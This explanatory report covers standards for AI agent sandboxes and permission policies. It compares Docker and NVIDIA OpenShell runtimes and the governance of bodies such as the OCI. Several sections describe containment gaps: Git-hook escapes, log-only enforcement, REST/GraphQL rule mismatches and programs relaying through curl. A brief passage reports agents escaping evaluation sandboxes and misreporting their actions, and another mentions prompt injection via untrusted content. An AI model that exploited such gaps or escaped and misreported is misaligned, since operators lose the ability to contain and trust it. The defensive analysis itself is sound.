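# Who should control the standards for AI agent sandboxing and permission policy

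## What agent sandboxes and permission policies are, and which parts can be standardised

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It runs commands, edits files and calls online services, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. A coding agent might copy a software project, install the packages it depends on, change a few files, run the tests and propose the change to the project's maintainers, without human input between steps.

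An agent with that much access can do damage by mistake or under an attacker's influence. Companies therefore increasingly run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. They also write a permission policy, a machine-readable statement of which files, networks, credentials and tools the agent may use. The runtime is the software that creates the sandbox, runs the agent in it and applies the policy. In 2026 several companies released open-source runtimes and policy formats, but the formats differ. This raises the question of whether the industry should adopt common standards and, if so, who should control them.

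### Why an agent's access is hard to fix in advance

A payroll program reads the same database and writes the same reports every month, so an administrator can list the resources it needs and grant access once. Nobody can write such a list in advance for an agent, because the access it needs depends on the task and on what it encounters while working, such as a missing package, a failing test or documentation on an unanticipated website.

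The chip maker NVIDIA, which publishes an open source agent runtime called OpenShell, sees a trade-off in how much access to give agents. Agents are most useful when they can read files, install packages, call other services and use credentials, but the same access lets them upload source code to a stranger's server or read the keys to a cloud account. Dupuis, of the container software company Docker, calls an agent "a probabilistic actor" in *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec*. It will install a package that needs administrator rights, open a network port nobody planned for, and try something else when the first attempt fails.

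Dupuis also describes his own habit of granting access a piece at a time, through a shared folder, a token that can do more than the job requires, and a firewall rule left broad because narrowing it would have taken longer. Each is defensible alone, but together they undo the isolation he wanted from the sandbox. No file records them, so he can't hand the setup to a colleague or compare it with last week's. His account calls for some caution because he is introducing a format that addresses exactly this problem, but the problem is familiar to anybody who has looked after a shared computer.

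Agents also follow instructions from untrusted content, as LangChain's *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* mentions. A web page or a file in a software project can contain text that redirects the agent, even if the person who started it has good intentions. The usual remedy is an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that allows or blocks each action according to the policy. According to NVIDIA, this component sits outside the agent so that the model's output cannot influence it.

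### Kernel restrictions, containers and microVMs

The lightest kind of sandbox relies on the operating system's kernel, the core program that every other program must go through to open a file or a network connection. Linux's version is called Landlock. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2025) explains that a process gives the kernel a set of rules and then applies them to itself. The rules then bind that process and every process it starts. The process can add restrictions but can never remove one.

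Landlock controls files folder by folder. Its network rules are much coarser because they are based on port numbers. Port 443 carries nearly all encrypted web traffic, so a rule that permits it permits most of the web, and a policy for particular websites needs another component to enforce it. Protection also varies with the age of the kernel. Salaün recommends that developers check which version is running and enforce whatever it supports. This is sensible for users, but it means that identical rules can restrict more on one machine than on another.

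Landlock often works alongside seccomp, a Linux feature that filters the requests a program makes to the kernel. OpenShell uses seccomp to block requests that would let an agent inspect another process's memory or attach a new file system, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

A container goes further by giving a program its own view of the files, processes and network. The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines containers as operating system virtualisation combined with software packaging. Containers succeeded because of the packaging, which lets a developer ship a program with everything it needs. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so an agent that finds a flaw in that kernel may escape. Dupuis objects that a container suits one fixed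 workload that touches only what it was given, while an agent keeps probing.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It is isolated by a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product built this way, in which the agent can act as administrator inside the virtual machine because the design does not depend on restraining it there. Each sandbox needs the memory and disk space of a whole virtual machine. Docker sells microVM sandboxes, so it has a reason to rate containers poorly, but the separate kernel is a real technical difference.

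Even a strong sandbox can leave a developer exposed through the files shared with the agent. In Docker's simplest mode, the agent edits the developer's actual project folder. It can leave a script among the project's Git hooks, which Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, runs automatically when the developer next saves a version. The script then runs on the developer's own machine, outside the microVM, and the usual command for reviewing changes does not list it. A second mode prevents this by giving the agent a private copy of the project, but the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including password files the developer never meant to publish. The hypervisor works as intended in both modes. The modes differ in what the developer chose to share, which is a matter of policy.

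### One pull request, step by step

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug and is about to open a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into a project on the code-hosting service GitHub. GitHub requires a secret token as a credential. The developer could put the token in the sandbox, but then any program there could copy it, including a malicious package the agent had just installed. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, observes that the agent needs only the effect of the credential, not the credential itself.

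Docker's runtime works on that principle. The developer registers the token on the host, meaning the computer outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a meaningless placeholder. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* uses the pull request as its example, and Docker's *Architecture* gives the general sequence:

1. The agent runs GitHub's command-line program inside the sandbox. The program builds a request with the placeholder where the token should be.
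2. The request leaves the microVM through a proxy, a relay on the host that handles all outgoing web traffic. The proxy decrypts the request so that it can read it, which works because the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the policy. The request goes further only if a rule permits it.
4. The proxy fetches the real token on the host.
5. It overwrites the placeholder with the token and sends the request to GitHub.
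6. GitHub's reply comes back through the proxy. The pull request now exists, and the token has never been inside the sandbox.

The proxy enforces the policy here and also holds the keys. Under Docker's *Local policy*, a rule can name a website, or it can also match the method and path of a request, so that a developer can allow reading from a service while forbidding changes. A deny rule overrides an allow rule. If no rule matches, two of Docker's three presets block the request and ask the developer for approval, and the third lets it through.

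In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, OpenShell's default policy lets an agent read from GitHub but not write to it. When the agent tries to upload a file, the proxy blocks the request before it reaches GitHub. The log records the method, path, destination, applied policy and reason for the refusal. A token with more GitHub permissions would not have helped, so the developer has to add a rule, in this case for a single repository. The agent's next attempt then succeeds.

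The tutorial's sample policy also shows how hard it is to write exactly what one means. GitHub accepts pull requests through two interfaces, REST and GraphQL. The method and path of a REST request identify the operation, while every GraphQL request goes to the same address and contains the operation in its body. The sample policy permits every REST operation on the chosen repository, but through GraphQL it permits only reading and three kinds of change, all of them to issues and comments. An agent under this policy could open a pull request through REST but not through GraphQL, and a reviewer would have to know both interfaces to notice.

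Hiding the token prevents its theft but not its misuse. In a lesson from iximiuz Labs, a training site, a caller with permission to open a pull request could also merge it until the student wrote a rule against merging. Docker's sandboxes have a similar gap by default. They forward the developer's SSH agent, a helper program that signs and authenticates with private keys, so programs in the sandbox can request signatures even though they cannot copy the keys.

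### The layers that could each have a standard

The pull request passed through several parts that one company supplied together, but they can be supplied separately. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a design with separate adapters that connect the runtime to outside systems for computing, credentials and identity, so a customer can keep the systems it already has. Six layers could each have their own standard.

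| Layer | What a standard would settle | What goes wrong if products are incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation mechanism | What the boundary must stop, and which kernel or hypervisor features it needs | The same agent runs behind a strong boundary in one product and a weak one in another, and the customer may not know |
| Sandbox interface | The calls that create, pause, resume and delete a sandbox | Developers must rewrite part of their application whenever they change supplier |
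| Permission format | How an author writes down what an agent may reach and do | A security team must translate its policy by hand, and a slip can open access that nobody approved |
| Check before each action | What information reaches the enforcement point, and which answers it can return | A rule against merging pull requests has no effect in a product that checks only the name of the website |
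| Identity and delegated authority | How an agent proves which agent it is, for whom it acts and within what limits | The service at the other end cannot tell the agent from the person, and gives it all the person's powers |
| Audit log | What each product records about allowed and blocked actions | After an incident, investigators cannot join two products' records into one sequence of events |

The sandbox interface is the easiest of these to picture as a standard. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) notes that many suppliers have their own calls for creating and deleting sandboxes, and that an agent built directly on one supplier's calls becomes tightly coupled to that supplier. OpenSandbox, a project the foundation now hosts, offers one set of calls and translates them for the underlying system.

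A product's permission format tends to reflect what its enforcement point can detect, so permission formats and action checks are easy to confuse. OpenShell's network rules specify both the program that may connect and the destination. According to Docker's documentation, its local rules cover the destination and the request. A common format could include a field for the program, but the field would be useless in a runtime that cannot identify which program opened the connection. Docker also has a second enforcement point, a gateway that checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to use outside tools. Docker can therefore check the same action as a tool call or as a web request, depending on the route it takes.

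Identity looks like the least developed layer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes agents that open pull requests "on your behalf" with the developer's existing GitHub token, so GitHub cannot tell from the token that an agent made the request. OpenShell issues each sandbox a signed identity, but for communicating with OpenShell's own control software. In NVIDIA's tutorial, GitHub still receives the developer's personal token.

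Logs are closer to being standardised, at least in OpenShell, which can report security findings in OCSF, an open format for security events that other monitoring tools can read. *Network Control and Proxy-Managed Credentials*, from a Collabnix community workshop, shows that Docker's runtime has its own command for listing every request the proxy handled.

### Specification, implementation and default

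Within any of these layers, "the standard" can mean a document that states how a format or interface must behave (a specification), software that follows that document (an implementation), or what the software does when the user has changed nothing (a default configuration).

Kubernetes, the dominant open source system for running containers across many machines, shows how separate the three can be. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* specifies a format for rules about which connections a group of containers may make, but Kubernetes leaves enforcement to a separate network plugin. If the installed plugin lacks the feature, Kubernetes accepts a valid policy but the policy has no effect. minikube's *Network Policy* warns that a standard installation of minikube, a version of Kubernetes for a single computer, comes with a plugin that ignores such policies by design. Even with a suitable plugin, all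 traffic is allowed until somebody writes a policy. The specification also leaves undefined what a "deny all" policy does to ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, so some plugins may block it and others let it pass.

Agent runtimes raise the same issues. OpenShell blocks any destination that the policy does not list. It also has finer rules about methods and paths, but unless the policy author turns on enforcement, the runtime logs violations of these rules and forwards the requests anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to check that the rules are right before they break anything. This is a reasonable way to introduce a policy, but the default is easy to overlook. A sample in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* marks both GitHub and the npm package registry as read-only but turns on enforcement only for GitHub. Under the default, a forbidden write to npm would be logged but still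 go through, while one to GitHub would fail.

Defaults also favour some products over others. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* listed Anthropic's Claude Code as working with no changes, the open source agent OpenCode as partly covered, and OpenAI's Codex as needing a complete custom policy. The difference came from the default file, which was written with Claude Code's addresses in it, and not from the format itself. Users of the other agents had more work to do.

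The company behind an implementation can change the effect of a policy without changing the specification. In May, OpenShell by default let a sandbox start without Landlock if the kernel did not support it. According to NVIDIA's later guidance, a Landlock baseline is mandatory, and a sandbox that cannot apply it will not start. The same policy file now gives stronger protection because NVIDIA changed the runtime.

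Different groups may therefore need to control "the standard" at different layers, since the layers depend on different people and fail in different ways. Linux developers already maintain the kernel features that runtimes of every brand use for isolation. An interface for creating sandboxes is largely a convention, and a poor one mostly wastes programmers' time. A permission format determines what a security team can forbid, so a company that controls the format can shape it around its own enforcement point. Identity cannot work without the agreement of services such as GitHub, which may never run a sandbox themselves. Audit logs have to satisfy investigators whose interests may conflict with those of the company that produced the logs. Containers are already divided in this way. As Dupuis points out, the industry standardised the OCI image, the common container package format, but never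 the Dockerfile, the instructions from which developers build it.

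## What controlling a standard consists of, and when a standards body is neutral

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) image format, which the container industry now shares, began as Docker's own. In 2015 Docker donated it, along with the code for running containers, to the newly created OCI, and kept most of its other software. Control of a standard consists of several powers, and a company can give away some and keep the rest. Whether a donation makes a standard neutral therefore depends on which powers the company gives up. Governance is neutral when the rules prevent any single company from deciding alone what the standard contains or who conforms to it.

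| Power | What its holder decides |
|---|---|
| Licence | Who may copy, change and sell the text or the code, and on what terms |
| Trademark | Which products may use the standard's name |
| Accepting changes | Which contributions from outsiders enter the software |
| Editing the specification | What a product must do to follow the standard |
| Conformance suite | Which departures from the specification a test will catch |
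| Default settings | What happens to users who never open the policy file |
| Roadmap | Which features come next and which wait |
| Certification | Which products earn an official statement that they conform |

### An open licence settles only one of these

In September 2026 Docker published its Sandbox Kit Spec, a format for packaging an agent together with a list of what it may reach. The specification's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy the text, change it and build products on it. According to *Docker Commits to Bringing the Sandbox Kit Spec to the CNCF* (2026), Docker has also committed to contributing the specification to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the non-profit body that hosts Kubernetes, "for neutral governance". That commitment would be pointless if the licence already provided neutral governance. Until the transfer happens, a rival can implement the format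 or publish an altered version of it (a fork), but it has no right to use Docker's name and can't make Docker accept a new field or support the fork in its runtime.

Control of the tests can matter as much as control of the text, because whoever writes the tests decides which departures from the text have consequences. In April 2026 the Open Container Initiative (OCI) announced a rewrite of the tests for its distribution specification, which covers how registries, the servers that store container images, send and receive them. In *OCI Distribution Spec Conformance Redesign* (2026), the OCI told registry operators to expect reports of problems that the old tests had missed. A registry that passed in March could therefore show failures in April even though nobody had changed the registry or the specification. Nothing suggests that the OCI acted in bad faith, and users presumably want better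 tests.

Certification also requires somebody to decide that passing the tests earns a product an official label. The charter of the Open Container Initiative (2015) gives these powers to different groups. Developers write the specifications and tests, and anybody may take part. A Trademark Board, with one representative for each paying member company, controls the marks and sets the requirements for certification. A nine-person Technical Oversight Board decides which projects the initiative takes on and settles disputes.

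None of these groups controls default settings, which are part of each product. NVIDIA changed what OpenShell does when a machine lacks Landlock. Under a charter like the OCI's, that decision would still have been NVIDIA's unless the specification required a particular default.

### Five forms of governance

Suppose a security team wants to limit which programs may open a connection, but its permission format has no field for the program. How the format is governed determines whom the team has to persuade to add one.

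In a company-led project, an organization proposing a new field has to persuade one company's employees. They can agree the same afternoon, or refuse because the field would be awkward for the company's own enforcement point.

In a foundation project, a non-profit such as the CNCF or the Agentic AI Foundation holds the name and sets the rules, but the project's maintainers usually still decide whether to accept the change. If they all work for the company that started the project, the team may get the same answer as before.

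A membership consortium is a group of organisations that pay to develop standards together. The team's employer may have to join to get a vote. Money can also determine which work starts. The *Open Project Rules* (2021) of OASIS, a consortium for software standards, let a group open a project only if its sponsors' dues reach a set minimum.

A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has set procedures for comment, consensus and appeal. Yates and Murphy, who study the history of standard setting, trace the method to engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century. Technical committees work towards agreement, and companies then adopt the result voluntarily. The American National Standards Institute defines consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and requires an effort to resolve every objection. A formal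 body would hear the team's case, but probably not quickly.

A public authority decides the text of a government standard and can give it legal force. The team could lobby or respond to a consultation. Some agencies, such as NIST, also publish voluntary guidance, and governments often adopt standards written by private bodies.

The forms overlap in practice. The OCI is both a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation and a consortium with paying members.

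### What Docker gave up, and what became of CoreOS

Docker launched in March 2013. In December 2014 a rival company, CoreOS, introduced its own runtime, rkt, and container specification, appc. Philips, CoreOS's chief technology officer, recalled in *Proposal for a new project* (2016) that appc responded to concerns about how Docker's first image format identified, signed and named images.

CoreOS also moved first on governance. It put appc into a separate foundation with a written governance policy and maintainers from Google, Twitter and Red Hat, according to Data Center Knowledge's *CoreOS Gives Up Control of Non-Docker Linux Container Standard*. Google, VMware, Red Hat and Apcera announced their support. But Docker had more users, and appc's better governance did not close that gap. Docker's backers counted more than 500 million downloads of containers in its format within a year.

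In June 2015 Docker, CoreOS and nineteen other organisations announced what became the Open Container Initiative (OCI). According to the OCI's *Industry Leaders Unite to Create Project for Open Container Standards* (2015), Docker donated draft specifications for its format and runtime, together with the code of libcontainer, its library for creating containers, which it had repackaged as a program called runC. Docker kept the client, the tools around it and the orchestration software, which runs many containers together. Docker's *Open Container Project Foundation* puts the donated code at about 5% of the company's code.

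That percentage understates the importance of the gift, since every Docker container depended on the donated code. *Open Container Initiative Moving Fast* (Waters, 2015) quotes Docker's Chanezon calling it "the heart of Docker". But Docker had already been sharing the power to accept changes, as only two of libcontainer's seven maintainers worked for the company. The new project kept all seven and added one from CoreOS and one from Red Hat.

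The charter preserves Docker's division between what it gave and what it kept. It calls for "a strong bias to exclude" from the specification anything still undergoing significant innovation and debate, especially if suppliers are likely to compete on it. This probably made it easier for rivals to sign. A standards body with the same rule would have a reason to leave out agent permissions, because suppliers are competing on them now.

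The founders had promised a container format as well as a runtime, but work on the runtime came first. In February 2016 Philips proposed a separate project for images. He suggested starting from Docker's format rather than his own company's. Version 2.2 of Docker's format, the one he proposed using, by then had most of the properties CoreOS had wanted. He also wanted the new specification to cover how to name images and deliver them over HTTPS.

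Two members of the oversight board agreed within hours, but a third, Diogo Mónica, who worked for Docker, disagreed. He argued that naming and distribution were largely separate problems that could wait, and that the existing project was already working on the format. Philips replied that without at least one agreed delivery method, nobody could test whether two products worked together.

A third version of the proposal, *ACTION*, dropped transport mechanisms from the skills the maintainers would need. When the project began, the Open Container Initiative's *New Image Specification Project for Container Images* (2016) named security and federated naming as key components. *Open Container Initiative Continues Momentum with New Members* (2018) announced a distribution project, which the OCI added only that year. Docker's employees seem to have got their way on distribution but not on naming.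 They had to argue for both in public, which a company in sole control of a format never has to do.

The founders had allowed three months to set up the project and publish a draft. Version 1.0 of the runtime and image specifications took two years. The Linux Foundation's *Open Container Initiative (OCI) Releases v1.0 of Container Standards* (2017) still described certification as a future step.

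CoreOS's format, appc, did not last as a separate standard. Its developers stopped active work in late 2016 and directed interested people to the OCI on the project page. Appc's image format corresponds more or less directly to the OCI's, apart from signing and dependencies. The OCI had no equivalent of appc's method for discovering images, and its runtime specification left out pods, the groups of containers that appc could run together.

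The rkt runtime lasted a little longer. CoreOS contributed it to the CNCF in March 2017, and the foundation's technical committee voted to archive it in August 2019. CNCF (2019) explained that users had moved to other runtimes, contributors were leaving and known security flaws remained unpatched. The Linux Foundation still holds the trademark, but moving rkt to a neutral foundation did not secure enough people to maintain the software.

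The outcome was mixed for CoreOS. By 2017 Philips chaired the OCI's oversight board, and the common format did much of what appc was meant to do. But the format presumably also made it easier for users to leave rkt.

### Six principles from trade law

In 2000, the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for developing international standards. In the WTO working paper *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018) call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years. Weiss (2016) interprets the decision to mean that a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, whatever the body is called. ASTM, a private American standards organisation, published his article and has an interest in that interpretation. The interpretation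 is still useful because it lets anyone apply the principles to a software consortium.

The principles are openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and a development dimension, which concerns whether poorer countries can take part. The OCI is a fair test case because it has paying members.

Its technical work does well on the first three. Anyone may contribute, regardless of employer, and the members expressly disclaim any right to steer the technical direction in return for their money. The oversight board's discussions are open to the community, except on matters such as legal issues. No more than two of the board's nine members may work for the same company or its affiliates, and a proposal passes only with two-thirds of the votes cast. If all nine vote, it needs six votes, which must come from at least three employers. Two companies with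 two seats each could therefore block it.

Governance is less open where it depends on paid membership. Only companies that belong to the Linux Foundation and sign a membership agreement can vote on the Trademark Board, which decides what certification requires. These companies also elected five of the nine members of the first oversight board, while the maintainers elected four. A large user of containers could join, as Goldman Sachs did, but an individual developer could not.

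The OCI meets the principles of relevance and coherence fairly easily. It started from a format already used on a huge scale, and under its charter, developers should try to harmonise their work with other proposed standards, appc in particular. But the charter makes no provision for participants from poorer countries, and a government that wanted to treat the format as an international standard might object to that.

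By this test, the OCI is neutral in its technical decisions but only partly neutral in certification. However, the test covers only how people write a standard, so a software standards body could satisfy all six principles while one company supplied the only working implementation and chose every default.

### Packing a vote

A group of companies can also capture a standard without breaking the rules of the body that writes it. The best-known example involves the National Electrical Code, a wiring standard published by the National Fire Protection Association, a private American body. As Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* explains, many state and local governments adopt the code without significant changes, and many contractors and inspectors reject products that do not meet it.

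In 1980 the association's members were to vote on whether the code should approve plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires. Indian Head made plastic conduit, and its competitors made steel conduit. The steel interests recruited 230 new members to attend the meeting and vote no. Allied Tube recruited 155 of them, including employees and relatives, according to LexPlug's brief on the same case. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

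Indian Head appealed to the association's board of directors. The board let the vote stand, reasoning that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not violated them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. Allied claimed the immunity that American companies have when they lobby a government, since governments were going to adopt the code. In 1988 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence because the harm came directly from a private vote by people with a financial interest in the result.

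The law therefore provided a remedy, but only eight years after the meeting and through a case that a small competitor might not have been able to afford. A limit on votes per employer would probably have changed the result in 1980, since the margin was four votes and Allied brought in far more voters than that, but the limit would not have applied to relatives who worked elsewhere.

### How commercial stakes slow a committee

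Delay is a more ordinary complaint about standards bodies, and it is easier to measure. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Anyone may submit a draft. A committee sends a draft forward when the chair judges that it has "rough consensus", which in practice means support from well over half of the active participants. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, examined whether this process slowed as the internet became commercial.

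But commercially important standards may take longer because they are technically harder. Simcoe addresses this in a 2010 manuscript of the study by comparing two kinds of document that the IETF publishes through the same process, often from the same committees. The first kind is standards, which the IETF endorses. The second only shares information or describes experiments, so companies have little reason to fight over it. A slow chair or a backlog should delay both kinds, while a fight over who profits should delay mainly the standards.

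Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that IETF committees had received between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest with what he calls the "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of the internet domains on a committee's mailing list that ended in .com or .net. In simplified notation, his basic model is:

$$T = \alpha S + \beta C + \tau (C \times S) + \theta X + \varepsilon$$

Here T is the number of days from the first version of a document to the last. S equals 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document, C is the commercial percentage, X covers other influences such as the year and the technology, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β measures any delay that accompanies commercial participation in both kinds of document, and τ measures the extra delay for standards, which Simcoe attributes to conflict over who gains.

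He ran the main comparison on 773 standards and 393 other documents and estimated τ at 7.8 days per percentage point of commercial participation. That participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly 234 extra days, or nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days.

The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same committee, and rose to 12.3 days when he corrected for the possibility that authors move contested drafts off the standards track. Both results remained statistically significant, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, though its exact size is uncertain.

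The effect was largest for standards governing applications and data transport, where companies were releasing new products, and much weaker for the older layers beneath. If agent standards follow the same pattern, suppliers will find it harder to agree on a permission format than on the kernel features under it.

In Simcoe's theoretical model, the technology improves while the committee argues, so some delay leads to a better standard. Delay becomes excessive when the winner gains privately and has no easy way to compensate the losers. Standards that took longer were cited more afterwards, but this may be because important standards attract both more argument and more citations. Simcoe measured time, not influence, so his data can't be used to tell whether the companies got the text they wanted.

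### What standards bodies do about it

Simcoe suggests that the wish for speed may explain the growth of consortia like the one behind Bluetooth, in which a handful of large companies typically organise the work. This makes the process faster but less open. Openness also has a drawback, since easy membership let the steel makers pack the meeting. The IETF's rough consensus makes packing harder because decisions don't depend on a simple head count. But it relies heavily on the chair's judgement, so the IETF gives its whole community a last chance to comment and lets people appeal to a steering group.

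Besides its cap of two seats per employer, the OCI has open participation and a route for appeals. Chanezon told eWeek (*Open Container Initiative Drives Forward With Governance Model*) that the oversight board's goal was "to be an appeals board" for developers who disagreed about technical features. Disputes the board can't settle go to the Linux Foundation's executive director and, if necessary, to the foundation's directors.

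An appeal helps only if the people who hear it may look beyond the letter of the rules, which the fire association's board declined to do. The cap is limited too, because it applies to each employer separately, so three companies selling similar sandboxes and wanting the same thing could supply all six votes a proposal needs.

In his timetable for the image format, Philips proposed releasing version 1.0 together with two independent implementations, both beyond the experimental stage. A permission format that worked only with one company's enforcement point would fail that requirement, however many members voted for it.

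## NVIDIA OpenShell and the case for letting one company lead

NVIDIA writes both the OpenShell policy format and the runtime that enforces it, so it can change either without waiting for another company. This has helped the project move quickly. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source software, dates the code repository to 24 February 2026. NVIDIA announced OpenShell the following month and, after several redesigns, had reached version 0.1.7 by late November. OpenShell is therefore a good test of whether a standard for agent permissions is better off under one company's control, at least for now.

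### How OpenShell confines an agent

NVIDIA (2026) lists four components of the system. The gateway is the management server, which creates and deletes sandboxes and stores their policies. Each sandbox holds one agent workload and has a supervisor, which checks outgoing requests and keeps the real credentials. The policy prover works out what a policy would permit and compares that with a limit the organisation sets.

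In NVIDIA's documentation from May, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. By October, it ran completely separately. An agent that breaks through its restrictions must now cross another boundary before it can attack the supervisor, which checks its requests.

Under Docker or Podman, a similar system for running containers, the agent's container has no network connection, only a private channel to the supervisor, which makes approved connections on its behalf. Ordinary proxies often depend on a program using a setting that tells it where to send its traffic. In OpenShell, a program that ignores the setting still can't bypass the supervisor.

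OpenShell applies its kernel restrictions before any agent code runs. According to NVIDIA, the sandbox first confirms it is running without administrator powers, then installs a seccomp filter and waits for the supervisor to approve the boundary. It then applies Landlock and further filters to the process that will become the agent. These filters block 21 kinds of kernel request outright, and users have no setting to turn them off.

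OpenShell uses Landlock at two levels. A mandatory baseline, which needs Linux 6.2 or an equivalent update, hides the private channel from the agent. The customer's own file rules then add restrictions. By default, OpenShell may skip a file rule that it can't apply and record a high-severity warning. Customers can choose to have the sandbox refuse to start instead.

### The policy file

An OpenShell policy is a YAML file, a plain-text format that people often use for software settings. This invented example lets an agent work on an online shop and read, but not change, the tickets in a support system:

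```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/sandbox/shop, /tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: sandbox
network_policies:
  support_tickets:
    endpoints:
      - host: tickets.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
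```

The file section lists folders the agent may read and folders it may also change. The agent can't access any other folders. The Landlock line makes OpenShell stop if it can't apply those rules in full. The process section sets the user account the agent runs under, and OpenShell rejects a policy that specifies the administrator's account. Each network entry lists destinations and the programs that may contact them.

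Suppose the agent runs curl, a common program for sending web requests, to fetch a ticket. The supervisor identifies the program and checks it, the destination and the port against the policy. It also looks up the destination's IP address, since an innocent-looking name can lead to an internal server. Then it decrypts the request to check the HTTP method. The read-only setting permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, so the agent can fetch the ticket with a GET request. An attempt to close the ticket with a POST request would return an error.

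A Python script couldn't fetch the same ticket directly, because the policy doesn't list Python, but it could start curl to make the connection. The program rule therefore restricts which tools open connections more than it restricts who directs them. OpenShell also records a program's digital fingerprint when it first encounters the program, and refuses the connection if the fingerprint later changes. This catches a program that has been replaced, but not one that was malicious from the start.

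NVIDIA explains that the file and process sections are fixed once a sandbox exists, while an operator can change the network section as the agent works. When OpenShell blocks an unlisted destination, it shows the request to the operator. If the operator approves it, the approval lasts until somebody deletes the sandbox. This is convenient for exploratory work, but one hurried approval can widen a long-running agent's access for as long as it runs.

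### How the prover checks a ceiling

A security team may want developers to write their own policies within limits the organisation has approved. Comparing two policy files by eye is unreliable because a single wildcard can cover an unlimited number of web addresses. Testing covers only a sample of them. The prover instead turns the comparison into a logic problem for Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions.

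Let x be a possible action, described by features such as its program, destination, port, method and path. C(x) is true if the candidate policy allows the action, and M(x) is true if the organisation's maximum allows it. The prover asks whether this statement can be true:

$$\exists x : C(x) \land \neg M(x)$$

Z3 checks whether the candidate allows any action that the maximum does not. If Z3 shows that there is none, the candidate stays within the maximum. Otherwise, Z3 produces an example.

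Suppose the maximum lets GitHub's command-line program read a company's repositories but write only to their issues and pull requests. A developer who wants the agent to open pull requests uses a wildcard to permit POST requests to every path in one repository. Z3 might return a POST request to the path that merges one branch into another. A reviewer who would have overlooked the wildcard can now see a specific action it allows.

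NVIDIA's *OpenShell* limits the guarantee to "modeled permissions", meaning those that the prover represents in logic. An early version of the ceiling check could not handle deny rules, GraphQL operations or calls to particular MCP tools, so it returned "unsupported" for policies that contained them and withheld approval. This was safe, but a security team that relied on those features would have had to go back to reading the file. zredlined's planning entry for the project, *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, listed tool permissions and reasoning across several sandboxes among the planned extensions.

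The prover also gives its maintainers influence over the format. A cautious organisation can't automatically approve a new field that the prover can't model. If organisations come to depend on the ceiling check, the maintainers' decisions about what to model next will resemble control of a conformance suite.

A proof that the rules forbid an action also helps only if the proxy enforces them. In November, by default, OpenShell still only logged individual web requests that broke the rules.

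### Gaps that NVIDIA documents

NVIDIA's security guidance describes the risk of relaxing each control, and several of these risks remain even in a careful configuration. The agent could send source code or conversations to any server it is permitted to contact, including one it has a legitimate reason to use. OpenShell can limit the kind of request, but a permitted request can still contain private data.

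If a policy author names a web service but leaves out the protocol, OpenShell permits every method and path on that service. It relays traffic that doesn't use web protocols, such as a database connection, without inspecting it. It also doesn't remove secrets from a program's output, so a developer who pastes an error message into a public bug report may also publish a key.

Other protections depend on systems outside OpenShell. On Kubernetes, the customer must supply a network plugin that enforces the outer barrier against direct connections. Another Kubernetes protection limits an agent that escapes its container to an ordinary user's powers on the host. NVIDIA has not verified that this protection works with its own plugin for graphics processors, so it recommends separate testing before customers turn it on for machines that have them. The gap is awkward for a maker of graphics processors,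 but by publishing it NVIDIA at least lets customers plan around it.

### Sentry and the Open Agent Safety Platform

An attacker who took over the whole host machine could interfere with a supervisor running on it as software. NVIDIA's second layer, Sentry, runs instead on a BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU) that has its own processor and handles a server's network traffic.

NVIDIA (2026) introduced this combination in September as the Open Agent Safety Platform. Several leading AI labs had recently reported that agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them during evaluations. Some had also misreported what they did. NVIDIA compared the remedy to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating web pages and no longer trusting their code.

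The platform is a reference design, a published plan for combining particular components. OpenShell runs on NVIDIA's Vera processor, and the BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the AI model. At its GTC Berlin conference in October, NVIDIA announced the OpenShell reference architecture, which describes the same arrangement in more detail.

Sentry has two main sources of evidence. Its gateway, DOCA Tower, decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against rules. DOCA Argus examines the memory of the agent's environment from outside. According to NVIDIA (2026), Sentry can combine the two, for example by allowing a request only if it comes from an approved container whose processes are intact. Sentry can cut off an agent within milliseconds and keeps tamper-evident records for investigators.

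It also uses AI models to classify an agent's communications and look for behaviour that has drifted from the agent's purpose. A classifier can miss an attack or stop a harmless agent, and a customer can't learn its limits by reading a policy file, as they could with a rule about a web address. The phrase "deterministic governance", which NVIDIA uses to promote OpenShell, doesn't fit this part of the wider platform.

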